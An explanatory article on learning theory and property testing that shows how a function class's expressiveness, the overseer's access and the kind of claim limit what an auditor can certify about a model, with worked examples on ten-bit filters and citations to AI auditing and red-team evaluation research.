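# How the expressiveness of a function class limits what an outside overseer can verify

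## Function classes, access and kinds of claim

An outside overseer is anyone who must vouch for a function they did not build, such as an auditor examining a company's AI model, a client who has bought a trained classifier, or a regulator investigating an accident. The overseer knows something in advance about what kind of function it could be, has limited access to it, and must accept or reject a claim about it. Computer scientists have studied this situation since the 1970s in fields such as learning theory, property testing and interactive proofs.

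The overseer's observations of the function are also consistent with other functions, some of which may violate the claim. To certify the claim, the overseer must rule out those that do. This can take more work when there are more functions to consider, although for some claims the number hardly matters.

A small filter illustrates most of the definitions. It reads a string of ten bits and outputs 1 (flag it) or 0 (let it pass). There are 1,024 such strings, so a filter amounts to a table with 1,024 yes-or-no entries. The number of possible tables is 2^1024, which has 309 digits.

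### The hypothesis class

Suppose the overseer knows that the filter reads its ten bits as a binary number between 0 and 1,023, and outputs 1 exactly when that number is at least some cut-off. Only 1,025 filters remain, one for each cut-off from 0 to 1,024, and the last never outputs 1. These filters make up the overseer's hypothesis class, the set of functions the overseer cannot rule out before checking begins. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a hypothesis class as "the set of possibilities the learner is willing to entertain", which is typically far smaller than the set of all functions.

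If the overseer knows that the filter is a cut-off filter, one trial can settle the claim that it never outputs 1. The overseer runs it on 1111111111, the largest number, and if the output is 0 there, it is 0 everywhere. If the filter could be any table, even getting 0 on 1,023 different strings doesn't settle the claim, because one possible table outputs 1 only on the untried string. This difference comes from the set of functions the overseer has to consider, since the filter itself may be the same in both cases.

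The class therefore contains the functions the overseer cannot rule out, which may differ from those the machinery could compute. A neural network architecture can compute a vast range of functions, and training may only ever reach a few of them, but an overseer who does not know which few must allow for all of them. An overseer can also pick too small a class. If the filter is not a cut-off filter, the single trial on 1111111111 proves nothing about the other strings. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, treat the choice of class as a way to express prior knowledge, and describe a similar tradeoff for learners: a rich class is more likely to contain a good function, but takes more data to search.

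### What the overseer can reach

With *sample access*, the overseer sees the filter's outputs on strings drawn at random. With *query access*, which auditors usually call black-box access, the overseer chooses the strings but still sees only the outputs. With *white-box access*, the overseer has the full description of the filter, such as its code or weights.

The type of access makes a large difference when checking the claim that the cut-off filter never outputs 1. With query access, the overseer needs only one trial, on 1111111111. With sample access and uniform draws, that string turns up once in 1,024 draws on average, and until it does, the overseer cannot tell a filter that flags nothing from one that flags only the largest number. With white-box access, the overseer can read the cut-off from the code if the code is legible, but otherwise still has to work out what the code does. For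 ten-bit strings, running the code on every string is enough, but with 300 bits there are about 2 × 10^90 strings, too many to run.

Writers on AI auditing use similar levels of access but disagree about the middle ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box, gray-box and white-box access, each including the one before, and treats "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, documentation and logs separately. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses grey-box access to mean a partial view of the internals, such as neural activations or log-probabilities. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access covers a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool-call traces but not its weights, and white-box access also includes the training data. The disagreement is substantive because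 activations are facts about the function itself, while training records are facts about where the function came from and help an overseer mainly by shrinking the hypothesis class.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model, and as the least that an audit should have. Learning theory also considers a weaker form, sample access, in which the overseer sees the function's outputs only on randomly drawn strings. An overseer with query access who knows the distribution can imitate sample access by drawing strings at random, but sample access cannot imitate query access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside evaluators of the largest AI models often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. Even then, sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast input space, as *Expanding External Access To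 Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out. Evaluators can therefore miss behaviour that appears only on untried inputs, and their results depend on how they elicit the model's behaviour.

### What the claim is about

Suppose a reviewer has decided the correct label for every string. An *average claim* concerns the filter's mean behaviour under some distribution, such as "on uniformly drawn strings, the filter disagrees with the reviewer at most 5% of the time". A *universal claim* concerns every input, such as "the filter never outputs 1". A *best-in-class claim* compares the filter with every filter in a given class, such as "no cut-off filter has an error rate more than one percentage point below this one's".

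An average claim allows exceptions. A filter that flags one string out of 1,024 passes 99.9% of uniform draws, so the claim that it passes at least 99% of them is true. Because exceptions are allowed, a random sample can settle an average claim, and the number of samples needed does not depend on the function class. However, the claim holds only for the distribution it names. If the strings in use come from somewhere else, or if someone picks them to find the exception, the average may be of little use. Aaronson thinks the most serious drawback of the standard model of learning is its assumption that future cases come from the same distribution as the sample.

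Best-in-class claims resemble average claims but are harder to verify. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier with a 15% error rate, which could be excellent or very poor compared with the rest of its class. The overseer can estimate the 15% from a sample, but must compare it with the lowest error that any function in the class achieves. That minimum depends on every filter in the class, whether there are 1,025 or 2^1024.

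### Shattering and VC dimension

The number of different output patterns a class can produce on the inputs in question matters more to an overseer than the number of functions it contains. Counting functions is a crude measure of expressiveness because a class can be infinite even when its functions are all much alike, as with cut-offs on the real line.

A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces that labelling. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If the class shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

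Cut-offs on a line have VC dimension 1. A single point can get either label, depending on which side of it the cut-off falls, but two points cannot get every combination of labels, since no cut-off gives 1 to the smaller number and 0 to the larger.

Next, let the filter output 1 on a union of at most k intervals. Any labelling of 2k points contains at most k separate runs of 1s, and a separate interval can cover each run, so the class shatters 2k points. With 2k + 1 points, the labelling 1, 0, 1, …, 0, 1 has k + 1 runs of 1s, so k intervals cannot produce it. The VC dimension is therefore 2k, which *Active Property Testing* (2011) also uses.

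The class of all functions on N points shatters the whole set by definition, so its VC dimension is N. On the ten-bit strings, the VC dimension of the interval filters rises from 2 to 1,024 as k rises from 1 to 512. At k = 512 the class contains every table, because every table is a union of at most 512 intervals.

A finite class H has VC dimension at most log₂|H|, since shattering d points takes 2^d functions. The number of adjustable parameters is a worse guide to VC dimension. It happens to track the VC dimension in the examples above, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a class of sine-wave classifiers on the line with one parameter, the frequency, and infinite VC dimension.

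### Learning from samples

An overseer who can learn a close approximation of the whole function can check average and best-in-class claims against that approximation. A verification method is therefore interesting mostly when it takes fewer resources than learning the function.

The usual model is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives m inputs drawn independently from an unknown distribution, each with its correct label, and must output a function h. In the *realizable* version some function in the class makes no errors, and h must have error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. The *agnostic* version drops that promise. The labels may be noisy, or follow a rule from outside the class, and the learner only has to come within ε of the best the class can do:

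error(h) ≤ (lowest error of any function in H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

This is the guarantee that a best-in-class claim asserts.

For a finite class the realizable case has a short proof, which Aaronson gives. A function with error above ε agrees with m independent labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such functions, so the chance that any of them survives the sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

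m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

With ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the formula gives 231 samples for the 1,025 cut-off filters. A direct argument about where the cut-off can lie reduces this to 106, regardless of the number of cut-offs, which suggests that counting functions overstates the difficulty. For the class of all filters, the formula gives 14,288 samples, or about fourteen per string, so an overseer with query access would do better to query every string once and record the filter's output.

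For agnostic learning of a class with VC dimension d, the necessary number of samples is of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give upper and lower bounds of this form that differ only by a constant factor. In the realizable case, ε replaces ε², up to a factor of log(1/ε). If d is infinite, no finite sample is enough.

The dependence on d is unavoidable. Suppose the class contains all filters and a learner sees 511 labelled strings. The *no-free-lunch theorem* shows that there is a distribution, and a filter with no errors on it, for which, with probability at least 1/7, the learner's output is wrong on at least an eighth of the draws. As with the untried string, the labels the learner has seen carry no information about the labels of the other strings.

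What makes the upper bound work is *uniform convergence*. For one filter, fixed before the draw, the error rate on a large sample is probably close to the true rate. A learner who wants to pick the best filter needs more than this, because the sample has to be accurate for every filter in the class at the same time:

|error on the sample − true error| ≤ ε, for all h in H.

Once every filter's error on the sample is within ε of its true error, the filter with the lowest sample error is within 2ε of the best in the class. Each filter has a small chance of looking better or worse on the sample than it is, and over a large class those chances add up. At ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the standard bound is 2,447 samples for the cut-off filters and 143,017 for all filters. A class of yes-or-no functions either has uniform convergence, PAC learnability and finite VC dimension, or has none of the three.

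*Rademacher complexity* measures the same kind of richness as VC dimension, but on a particular sample rather than in the worst case over all distributions. Outputs are written as +1 and −1, and each of the n sample points gets a random label σᵢ from a fair coin toss. The average (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) measures how well a function h agrees with these labels. The Rademacher complexity is the highest value of this average for any h in the class, averaged over the coin tosses. A class with a single member scores 0, and the cut-off filters score at most 0.12 on the full set of 1,024 strings. A class that can fit any labels scores 1, the maximum. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) expected a value of about 1 for many neural networks after seeing them fit random labels perfectly. On average over samples, a function's true error can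 exceed its error on the sample by at most twice the Rademacher complexity, a bound that rules nothing out when the complexity is 1.

Neither measure takes account of computation. Aaronson considers a class of *pseudorandom functions*, one for each secret seed of n bits, which no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones. The class has at most 2^n members, so its VC dimension is at most n, and a number of samples proportional to n is enough to determine the function. But if the basic assumptions of modern cryptography hold, no efficient learner can predict the function's values on new inputs. The class is then as opaque to an overseer with limited computing power as the class of all functions, so computational power counts as a measure of expressiveness in its own right.

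### Completeness and soundness

An overseer who relies on random draws may reject a true claim or accept a false one. *Completeness* means that the overseer accepts true claims with high probability, and *soundness* means that the overseer rejects false claims with high probability. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since accepting every claim is complete and rejecting every claim is sound.

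Completeness and soundness matter most when the overseer has help. In the setting of Goldwasser and colleagues, a *verifier* with few resources exchanges messages with an untrusted *prover*, who may have far more data and computing power. Completeness concerns an honest prover, who follows the protocol. Soundness has to hold against every prover, including a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

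A prover can show that the ten-bit filter outputs 1 on at least one string by naming such a string, which the verifier then queries. This check is perfectly complete and perfectly sound for any function class. The opposite claim, that the filter never outputs 1, is hard to verify when any table is possible and the verifier has only query access. If the filter outputs 1 on exactly one string, a dishonest prover can send the same messages that an honest prover would send about the all-zero filter, and the verifier can detect the lie only by querying that string. If the string is equally likely to be any of the 1,024, q queries find it with probability at most q/1,024.

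## What random samples and chosen queries can certify

### The cost of an average claim

Suppose the overseer wants to know how often the filter disagrees with the reviewer on strings from some distribution. The obvious method is to draw m strings independently, run the filter on each, ask the reviewer for the correct labels, and report the fraction of disagreements. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, bounds the chance that this fraction is far from the true error rate. Weisstein, in *Hoeffding Inequality*, gives the general form, for sums of independent bounded quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes it becomes

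P(|error on the sample − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05), m is about 18,400. Halving the margin quadruples the number of samples, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles it.

The formula has no term for the function class or for the number of possible inputs. The proof explains why. It bounds the average of an exponential of the total deviation, which independence splits into one factor per draw, and then bounds each factor using only the fact that the outcome lies between 0 and 1. How the filter produces its outputs never enters. A filter on 300-bit strings therefore costs the same 18,400 samples as one on twenty-bit strings. (For the ten-bit filter, it is cheaper to check all 1,024 strings.)

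The function must be fixed before the sample is drawn. At ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the formula gives 1,060 samples for one finished filter, less than half the number needed for uniform convergence over the cut-off filters.

The same method works for other averages. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider a regulator who wants to know how much more often a lending model approves one group than another. The regulator can estimate this gap to within ε by querying the model on random members of each group, with on the order of 1/ε² queries, whatever class the model comes from. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 73,800 queries, half from each group, are enough to estimate the gap to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. The estimate holds only while the owner leaves the model unchanged.

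### What a clean record proves

Testers often report no failures. If the true failure rate is p, m independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^m. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/m, because ln 20 is nearly 3. So after m clean tests, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/m. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

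For rare failures, the rule needs far fewer samples than Hoeffding's inequality. To show that a failure rate is below 1%, the rule needs 299 tests with no failures, while the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality needs about 15,000. Again, neither number depends on the function class.

Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, and people then use it a billion times a day. The test bounds the failure rate at 0.03%, which allows 300,000 failures a day. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how often a faulty model would pass such a test. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing. One that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 90.5% chance, although it would fail 10,000 times a day. Bounding the expected number of failures at one a day would take three billion tests without a failure.

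These volumes are realistic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If a model gives harmless answers to all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts, the test can bound its rate of harmful answers at 0.57%. Kaur still argues against dismissing such tests, since they are large enough to rule out common failures.

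The tests also have to be independent. Many test sets contain families of prompts written from the same template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family will probably handle the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of tests. As a rough guide, 10,000 clean tests would count as about 2,900, and the bound would rise from 0.03% to 0.1%.

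For each query in a small test, Jones and colleagues measure the probability that the model gives the unwanted answer, instead of recording only whether it failed. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extrapolate it to forecast the risk over many more queries than they tested. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. The method assumes that the highest probabilities follow a particular curve, which amounts to an assumption about the function class, and a model with one isolated failure may not satisfy it.

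### When the inputs change

The 3/m bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the tests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets hardly any snow in testing and then goes to a driver in a snowy region. Suppose it snows on one test trip in 10,000 and the car always fails in snow. The car has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 test trips without a failure, even though it will fail on nearly every trip its owner takes.

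A weaker bound still holds if the overseer can limit how far the distribution has shifted. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times 3/m. With 10,000 clean tests and k = 100, that is 3%. Without a limit on k there is no bound, because nearly all inputs in use may come from a region where the system fails and which the tests almost never reach.

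Kaur compared two public test sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use. Prompts from real attackers may be much closer to the test sets, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

For a language model, the distribution also includes the randomness in the model's answers. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, repeatedly sampled one model's answers to a single prompt. They saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, where temperature controls how random the output is. The result at 0.7 lets an overseer bound the probability of harm only for that prompt at that temperature.

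### Why one altered point is enough

Random sampling alone cannot establish that a function never outputs 1, because 3/m is above zero for every m. Choosing the queries may not help either.

Suppose a universal claim holds for a function f on N inputs, and that for every input x the class also contains a function that differs from f only at x and violates the claim. An overseer who accepts f after fewer than N queries has not queried some input x. The function that differs from f at x would have given the same answers, so the overseer would have accepted it too. To certify the claim without error, the overseer therefore has to query all N inputs.

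In this *adversary argument*, an imagined opponent answers every query as f would and only afterwards chooses which untried input to alter. The argument also covers adaptive overseers, who choose each query based on earlier answers, because f and the copy altered at x give identical answers, and so lead to identical queries, until the overseer tries x.

Tolerating a small chance of error only slightly reduces the number of queries needed. If an overseer makes q queries at random, by any method, some input x has at most a q/N chance of being queried. The overseer can behave differently on f and on the copy altered at x only if it queries x, so its probabilities of accepting the two differ by at most q/N. To accept f with probability 95% and the altered copy with probability at most 5%, the overseer therefore needs at least 0.9N queries. If it only has to be right two times out of three, the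 same reasoning gives N/3, the figure in *Applications of the Adversary Method in Quantum Query Algorithms* (2014). For 64-bit inputs, N is about 1.8 × 10^19, and querying all of them at a billion a second would take 585 years.

Larger failure regions are easier to find, but choosing each query based on earlier answers still does not help if the region's location is random. Srivastava shows that when each input has probability ε of belonging to the region, m adaptive queries find it with probability at most mε.

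### Teaching dimension

The adversary argument needs the altered copies to be in the class. Where some of them are missing, the overseer may be able to skip inputs. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced the measure that counts how many inputs are still needed. (Shinohara and Miyano independently proposed the same basic idea.)

A *teaching set* for f is a set of inputs, labelled with f's outputs, that no other function in the class fits. The size of the smallest such set is the *teaching dimension* of f within its class, and the teaching dimension of the class is the largest among its members. Goldman and Kearns described a teacher choosing examples for a student, but an overseer can also use a teaching set as a test suite. If a hidden function from the class gives f's output on every input in the set, it must be f. No test suite with fewer inputs than f's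 teaching dimension can guarantee this.

Each input in a teaching set for f eliminates the functions that differ from f on that input, and together the inputs must eliminate every function except f. Finding the smallest teaching set is therefore a set-cover problem, which is NP-hard in general, but a simple greedy method finds a teaching set that is larger than the smallest by at most a logarithmic factor.

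Consider filters on a grid with d numerical features that output 1 exactly inside some rectangular box. Goldman and Kearns show that 2 + 2d queries certify any such box: two opposite corners, and one point just outside each of the 2d faces. With ten features, that is 22 queries, no matter how fine the grid is. But if the class also contains the filter that never outputs 1, certifying that filter takes a query at every point on the grid, because a box can be as small as a single point.

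Many universal claims are weaker than "this function is f". To verify one of them, the overseer needs to rule out only the functions that violate it. For example, one query at 511 is enough to establish that a cut-off filter passes every whole number below 512, although it doesn't reveal the cut-off.

### Two classes of VC dimension 1

Cut-off filters on N points have a teaching dimension of at most 2. To certify a particular cut-off, the overseer checks that the filter outputs 1 at the cut-off and 0 just below it. If the cut-off is at either end of the range, one query is enough.

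A *single-point filter* outputs 1 on exactly one input. The class of all single-point filters plus the all-zero filter also has VC dimension 1, since any one input can get either label but no filter gives 1 to two inputs. Certifying the all-zero filter takes all N queries, because each query eliminates only one single-point filter. Goldman and Kearns use essentially this example, with the labels reversed, to show that the teaching dimension can be arbitrarily larger than the VC dimension.

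On the ten-bit strings, the two classes even have the same number of members:

| | Cut-off filters | Single-point filters and the all-zero filter |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,025 | 1,025 |
| VC dimension | 1 | 1 |
| Teaching dimension | 2 | 1,024 |
| Queries to certify the all-zero filter | 1 | 1,024 |
| Adaptive queries to identify an unknown member, at worst | 11 | 1,024 |
| Average number of uniform random draws to certify the all-zero filter | 1,024 | about 7,700 |

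VC dimension is therefore the wrong measure for claims about every input. It determines how many random samples are needed to learn a function approximately. A single-point filter, which outputs 1 on exactly one of the N inputs, differs from the all-zero filter on only 1/N of uniform draws, so the all-zero filter approximates it well. But that one input disproves the claim that the filter never outputs 1.

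The VC dimension can also be larger than the number of chosen queries needed to certify a function. Goldman and Kearns construct a class of numbered functions in which each function has one input that distinguishes it from all the others, and its outputs on some further inputs give its number in binary. With 1,024 functions, the VC dimension is 10, but one query is enough to certify any of them.

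A short description does not guarantee a small teaching set. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) shows that the class of polynomially long monotone formulas, which combine their inputs using only AND and OR, has exponential teaching dimension. Cut-offs also lose their advantage on an infinite domain such as the rational numbers. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (Moran, Shpilka and colleagues, 2015) points out that no finite set of examples singles out a cut-off there, because there is always another cut-off between the nearest examples labelled 0 and 1.

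Moran and colleagues also discuss a less strict measure, the *recursive teaching dimension*, which is 1 for the single-point filters together with the all-zero filter. It assumes that the student first considers the functions that are easiest to teach. A teacher teaching a single-point filter would have shown its one flagged input, so a student who sees no examples can conclude that the filter is all-zero. This works only if the teacher is trying to help, and an overseer cannot assume that of a function's owner, since an owner with something to hide would also show no examples.

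### What random and adaptive queries change

Adaptive queries help most when each answer eliminates many functions. For cut-offs on a line, Zhu's *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (2012) gives an error of about 1/n after n random examples and about 1/2^n after n adaptive queries, because each adaptive query halves the interval that contains the cut-off. Adaptive queries can therefore identify an unknown function with fewer examples, but the number needed cannot fall below the teaching dimension because, as Goldman and Kearns observe, any sequence of queries that identifies a function is itself a teaching set for it. With the single-point filters, an answer of 0 eliminates only one candidate rather than half of them.

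Random queries help when violations are widespread. If every function in the class that violates the claim does so on at least a fraction γ of the inputs, then ln(1/δ)/γ uniform random queries expose any violator with probability at least 1 − δ, however many violators the class contains. Parity filters output 1 when an odd number of selected bits are 1. Their algebraic structure makes γ one half, since every parity filter except the all-zero one outputs 1 on half of all strings. Five random queries therefore expose any such filter with probability 97%. For both the cut-off filters and the single-point filters, γ is only 1/N, but the overseer knows which string to try only for the cut-off filters.

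Without such a guarantee, the overseer can still use random queries to establish the weaker claim that violations are rare. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an auditor who suspects that a lending model responds to an applicant's postcode. The auditor can query random pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode, looking for a pair that gets different decisions. If more than a fraction ε of pairs get different decisions, on the order of (1/ε) log(1/δ) queries will find one with probability at least 1 − δ, for any function class. If the auditor finds none, the postcode may still matter for a few pairs.

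If the auditor knows that the model is linear, one query can determine whether the postcode matters, provided that the owner also truthfully reports the nearest input that would have received the opposite decision. The difference between the two inputs is proportional to the model's weights, so the postcode matters exactly when the inputs differ in postcode.

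## Testing whether a function has a given structure

The single trial on the cut-off filter and the single query to the linear lending model both depend on the overseer knowing the function class. An overseer who doubts the owner's claim about the class can try to test that claim. *Property testing* is the study of how many queries or samples such tests need.

### Why "far" replaces "different"

A property of functions, such as being linear, corresponds to the class of all functions that have it. In *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (1998) require a tester to accept any function in the class with high probability, usually at least 2/3, and to reject any function that is *ε-far* from the class with high probability. A function is ε-far if it differs from each member of the class on at least a fraction ε of the inputs. The tester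 may give either answer for a function that is outside the class but closer than ε. The overseer can make both kinds of error as rare as they like by taking a majority vote over enough runs.

The function under test may be anything, so the overseer's hypothesis class contains all functions. The overseer tests whether the function belongs to a smaller class within that class.

Rejecting every function outside the class is usually impractical. A parity filter outputs 1 when an odd number of selected bits are 1. Changing one entry in its table produces a function that is no longer a parity filter, so by the adversary argument, certifying the original takes a query to nearly every input. The relaxed definition allows the tester to accept these altered copies, so the argument no longer applies.

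In exchange, the overseer learns less. For the property "never outputs 1", the relaxed test amounts to random sampling with the 3/m rule, which bounds how often the function outputs 1 but can't establish that it never does. Goldreich and colleagues give the example of a design that is good if its parts split into two groups with connections only between the groups. The tester may pass a bad design, but only one that needs few changes to fix. That guarantee is less reassuring to the user of a filter, who may encounter the faulty entries before anyone finds them.

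### The linearity test

A function f on bit strings is *linear* if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all strings x and y. Both strings and outputs are added bit by bit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. The linear functions are exactly the parity filters, including the all-zero filter, which selects no bits.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published a test for linearity in 1993. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, present one round of it in three steps:

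1. Draw two strings x and y independently and uniformly at random.
2. Query f on x, y and x + y.
3. Accept if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), and otherwise reject.

A linear function passes every round, while a function at distance ε from the nearest linear function fails each round with probability at least ε. For ε = 1%, 299 rounds (897 queries) therefore give at least a 95% chance of detecting any function that is at least that far from linear.

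For example, the cut-off filter with cut-off 768 outputs 1 exactly when the first two of its ten input bits are both 1, because 768 is 1100000000 in binary. It differs from the all-zero filter on a quarter of the strings, and no parity filter is closer. If the overseer draws x = 1000000000 and y = 0100000000, the filter outputs 0 on both but 1 on their sum, so it fails the round. It fails on 3/8 of all pairs of strings, so it fails at least one of seven rounds 96% of the time. The filter with cut-off 512 passes every round because it outputs the first bit, which makes it a parity filter too.

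The guarantee has a short proof, which O'Donnell and Tan credit to Bellare and colleagues. Write the outputs as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. For each set S of bit positions, let c_S be the average, over all strings, of the product of f and the parity on S. The product is +1 where the two agree and −1 where they differ, so

c_S = 1 − 2 × (distance from f to the parity on S).

A round passes when the product f(x)f(y)f(x + y) equals 1. Expanding f as a weighted sum of parities, with the c_S as weights, gives

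P(pass) = 1/2 + 1/2 Σ c_S³.

The squares of the c_S add up to 1, so the sum of their cubes is at most the largest c_S, which is the coefficient of the nearest parity. The probability of passing is therefore at most 1 minus the distance from f to that parity. For the filter with cut-off 768, three coefficients are 1/2, one is −1/2 and the rest are 0. Their cubes add up to 1/4, so the filter passes with probability 5/8.

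The number of queries needed to check that a function is close to some parity filter does not depend on n, the number of bits. It is 897 for both ten bits and 300. Finding out which parity filter one has, however, takes at least n queries, because there are 2^n parity filters on n bits and each answer is only one bit. The VC dimension of the class is also n, because parity filters shatter the n strings that contain a single 1.

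An overseer who knows that f is close to a parity filter can also calculate that filter's output on any string x, without knowing which parity it is. The overseer draws a random y and computes f(y) + f(x + y). Both y and x + y are uniformly random, so if f has distance ε from the parity filter, the answer is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε, and a majority vote over several draws improves this. This *self-correction* works even where f is wrong, so a user who runs the corrected version instead of f gets reliable parity outputs on every input, although the test only established that f matches the filter on most inputs.

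Testing whether a function of real numbers is linear also takes few queries. Arora, Kelman and Meir (2024), in *On Optimal Testing of Linearity*, give a test for continuous functions that makes on the order of 1/ε queries, for any distribution from which the overseer can draw samples. They also consider an opponent who changes up to t entries of the table after each answer. This opponent can defeat the original three-query test by guessing the third string from the first two. Testers with less predictable queries need on the order of log t + 1/ε queries, but if t is much larger than ε²2^n, no tester works.

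### Functions that use few inputs

A *k-junta* is a function that depends on at most k of its n input bits. For example, a lender might claim that its model uses only five of the 300 yes-or-no answers on an application form. The class of k-juntas has a VC dimension of at least 2^k because it contains every function of the first k bits.

If the overseer can choose each query after seeing the previous answers, testing for k-juntas takes on the order of k log k + k/ε queries. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) gives a different tester that uses at most on the order of k2^k + 1/ε queries. For ε below about 1/(k2^k), this is of order 1/ε, the fewest any tester can use. Neither bound depends on n.

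Testers avoid the dependence on n by dividing the input bits at random into blocks. The number of blocks depends on k but not on n, and is large enough that the bits that affect the output probably fall into different blocks. If two strings get different outputs, the overseer can change one into the other a few blocks at a time, halving the set of candidate blocks at each step, until it finds a block whose bits affect the output. Finding k + 1 such blocks proves that the function is not a k-junta. If the search finds k or fewer, the function is probably close to a k-junta.

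Bshouty and Haddad extend the approach to small decision trees, formulas and circuits. The number of queries again depends on the size of the circuit but not on n. Some of these testers take time exponential in the number of relevant bits.

A tester that must choose all its queries in advance needs more of them. Chen, Servedio and colleagues (2017), in *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing*, prove that such a tester needs about k^(3/2)/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors.

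The overseer needs far more queries if it must also accept functions that are only close to a k-junta. This variant, *tolerant testing*, suits trained models better, because a model's output may depend mostly on five answers but still slightly on the others. Chen and Patel (2023), in *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing*, prove that no polynomial in k bounds the number of queries required, even when the queries are adaptive.

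### Local violations and empty tests

The linearity test works because a function that is far from linear violates linearity in many places, and three outputs are enough to show each violation. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describes this as a connection between global and local properties. If a class has no such connection, a few queries reveal little, because a function far from the class can match a member on any small set of inputs.

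A test can also need few queries because nearly every function passes. Testing membership in the class of all functions takes no queries, and the overseer learns nothing when a function passes. The same is true when every function is close to a member of the class. Any ten-bit filter outputs 1 on a union of at most 512 intervals, and changing at most 12 entries, or 1.2% of the table, reduces the number of intervals to 500. At ε = 2%, a valid tester for unions of 500 intervals can therefore accept every filter without making any queries. Goldreich and colleagues point out a similar case for networks of N nodes. Any such network can be connected by adding at most N − 1 links, a negligible share of the roughly N² possible links, so a tester for connectedness can always accept.

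Enlarging a class means that its tester must accept more functions but has fewer to reject, so testing does not always get harder as the class grows. A class with one member is easy to test, and so is the class of all functions, while classes in between may be hard. Bshouty and Haddad note that a tester for one class need not work for a smaller or larger one.

How much a passed test proves also depends on how distance is measured. In *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, Czumaj and Sohler (2025) test neural networks by reading some of their weights. A network is far from a function if changing a fraction ε of its weights cannot make it agree with that function on all but a fraction δ of the inputs. For the simplest networks, with one hidden layer and one yes-or-no output, the overseer can test whether a network is close to one that always outputs 0 by reading a number of weights that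 does not depend on the network's size. Deciding exactly whether the network always outputs 0 is NP-hard. But Czumaj and Sohler also prove that every such network is close either to the constant 0 or to the function that outputs 1 on everything except the all-zero string. Under this measure, being close to a nearly constant function gives no information about how the network behaves with its present weights.

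### Learning as a way to test

Any method of *proper* learning, in which the learner must output a function from the class, gives a tester. Goldreich and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Run the learner on samples of f with accuracy ε/2. If it outputs nothing, reject.
2. Otherwise, estimate how often its output h disagrees with f, using on the order of (1/ε) log(1/δ) new samples.
3. Accept if the estimate is below 3ε/4.

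If f belongs to the class, h probably disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε/2 of the inputs, and the estimate stays below the threshold. If f is ε-far from the class, every function in the class disagrees with f on at least a fraction ε of the inputs. The learner only outputs functions in the class, so the estimate probably exceeds the threshold.

Testing therefore needs at most as many samples as learning, plus a small extra term. The number needed for learning grows with the VC dimension, and a tester is interesting when it needs fewer samples than that.

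The argument fails if the learner may output functions from outside the class, because the learner could then return a good approximation of f even though f is far from the class. Goldreich and colleagues show that this can make testing harder than learning. Their example is the class of functions that are an OR of at most k ANDs, for a fixed k. An algorithm can learn this class efficiently by outputting functions of another form, but testing membership from random samples under an arbitrary distribution is NP-hard. The obstacle is computing time, since a modest number of samples contains enough information.

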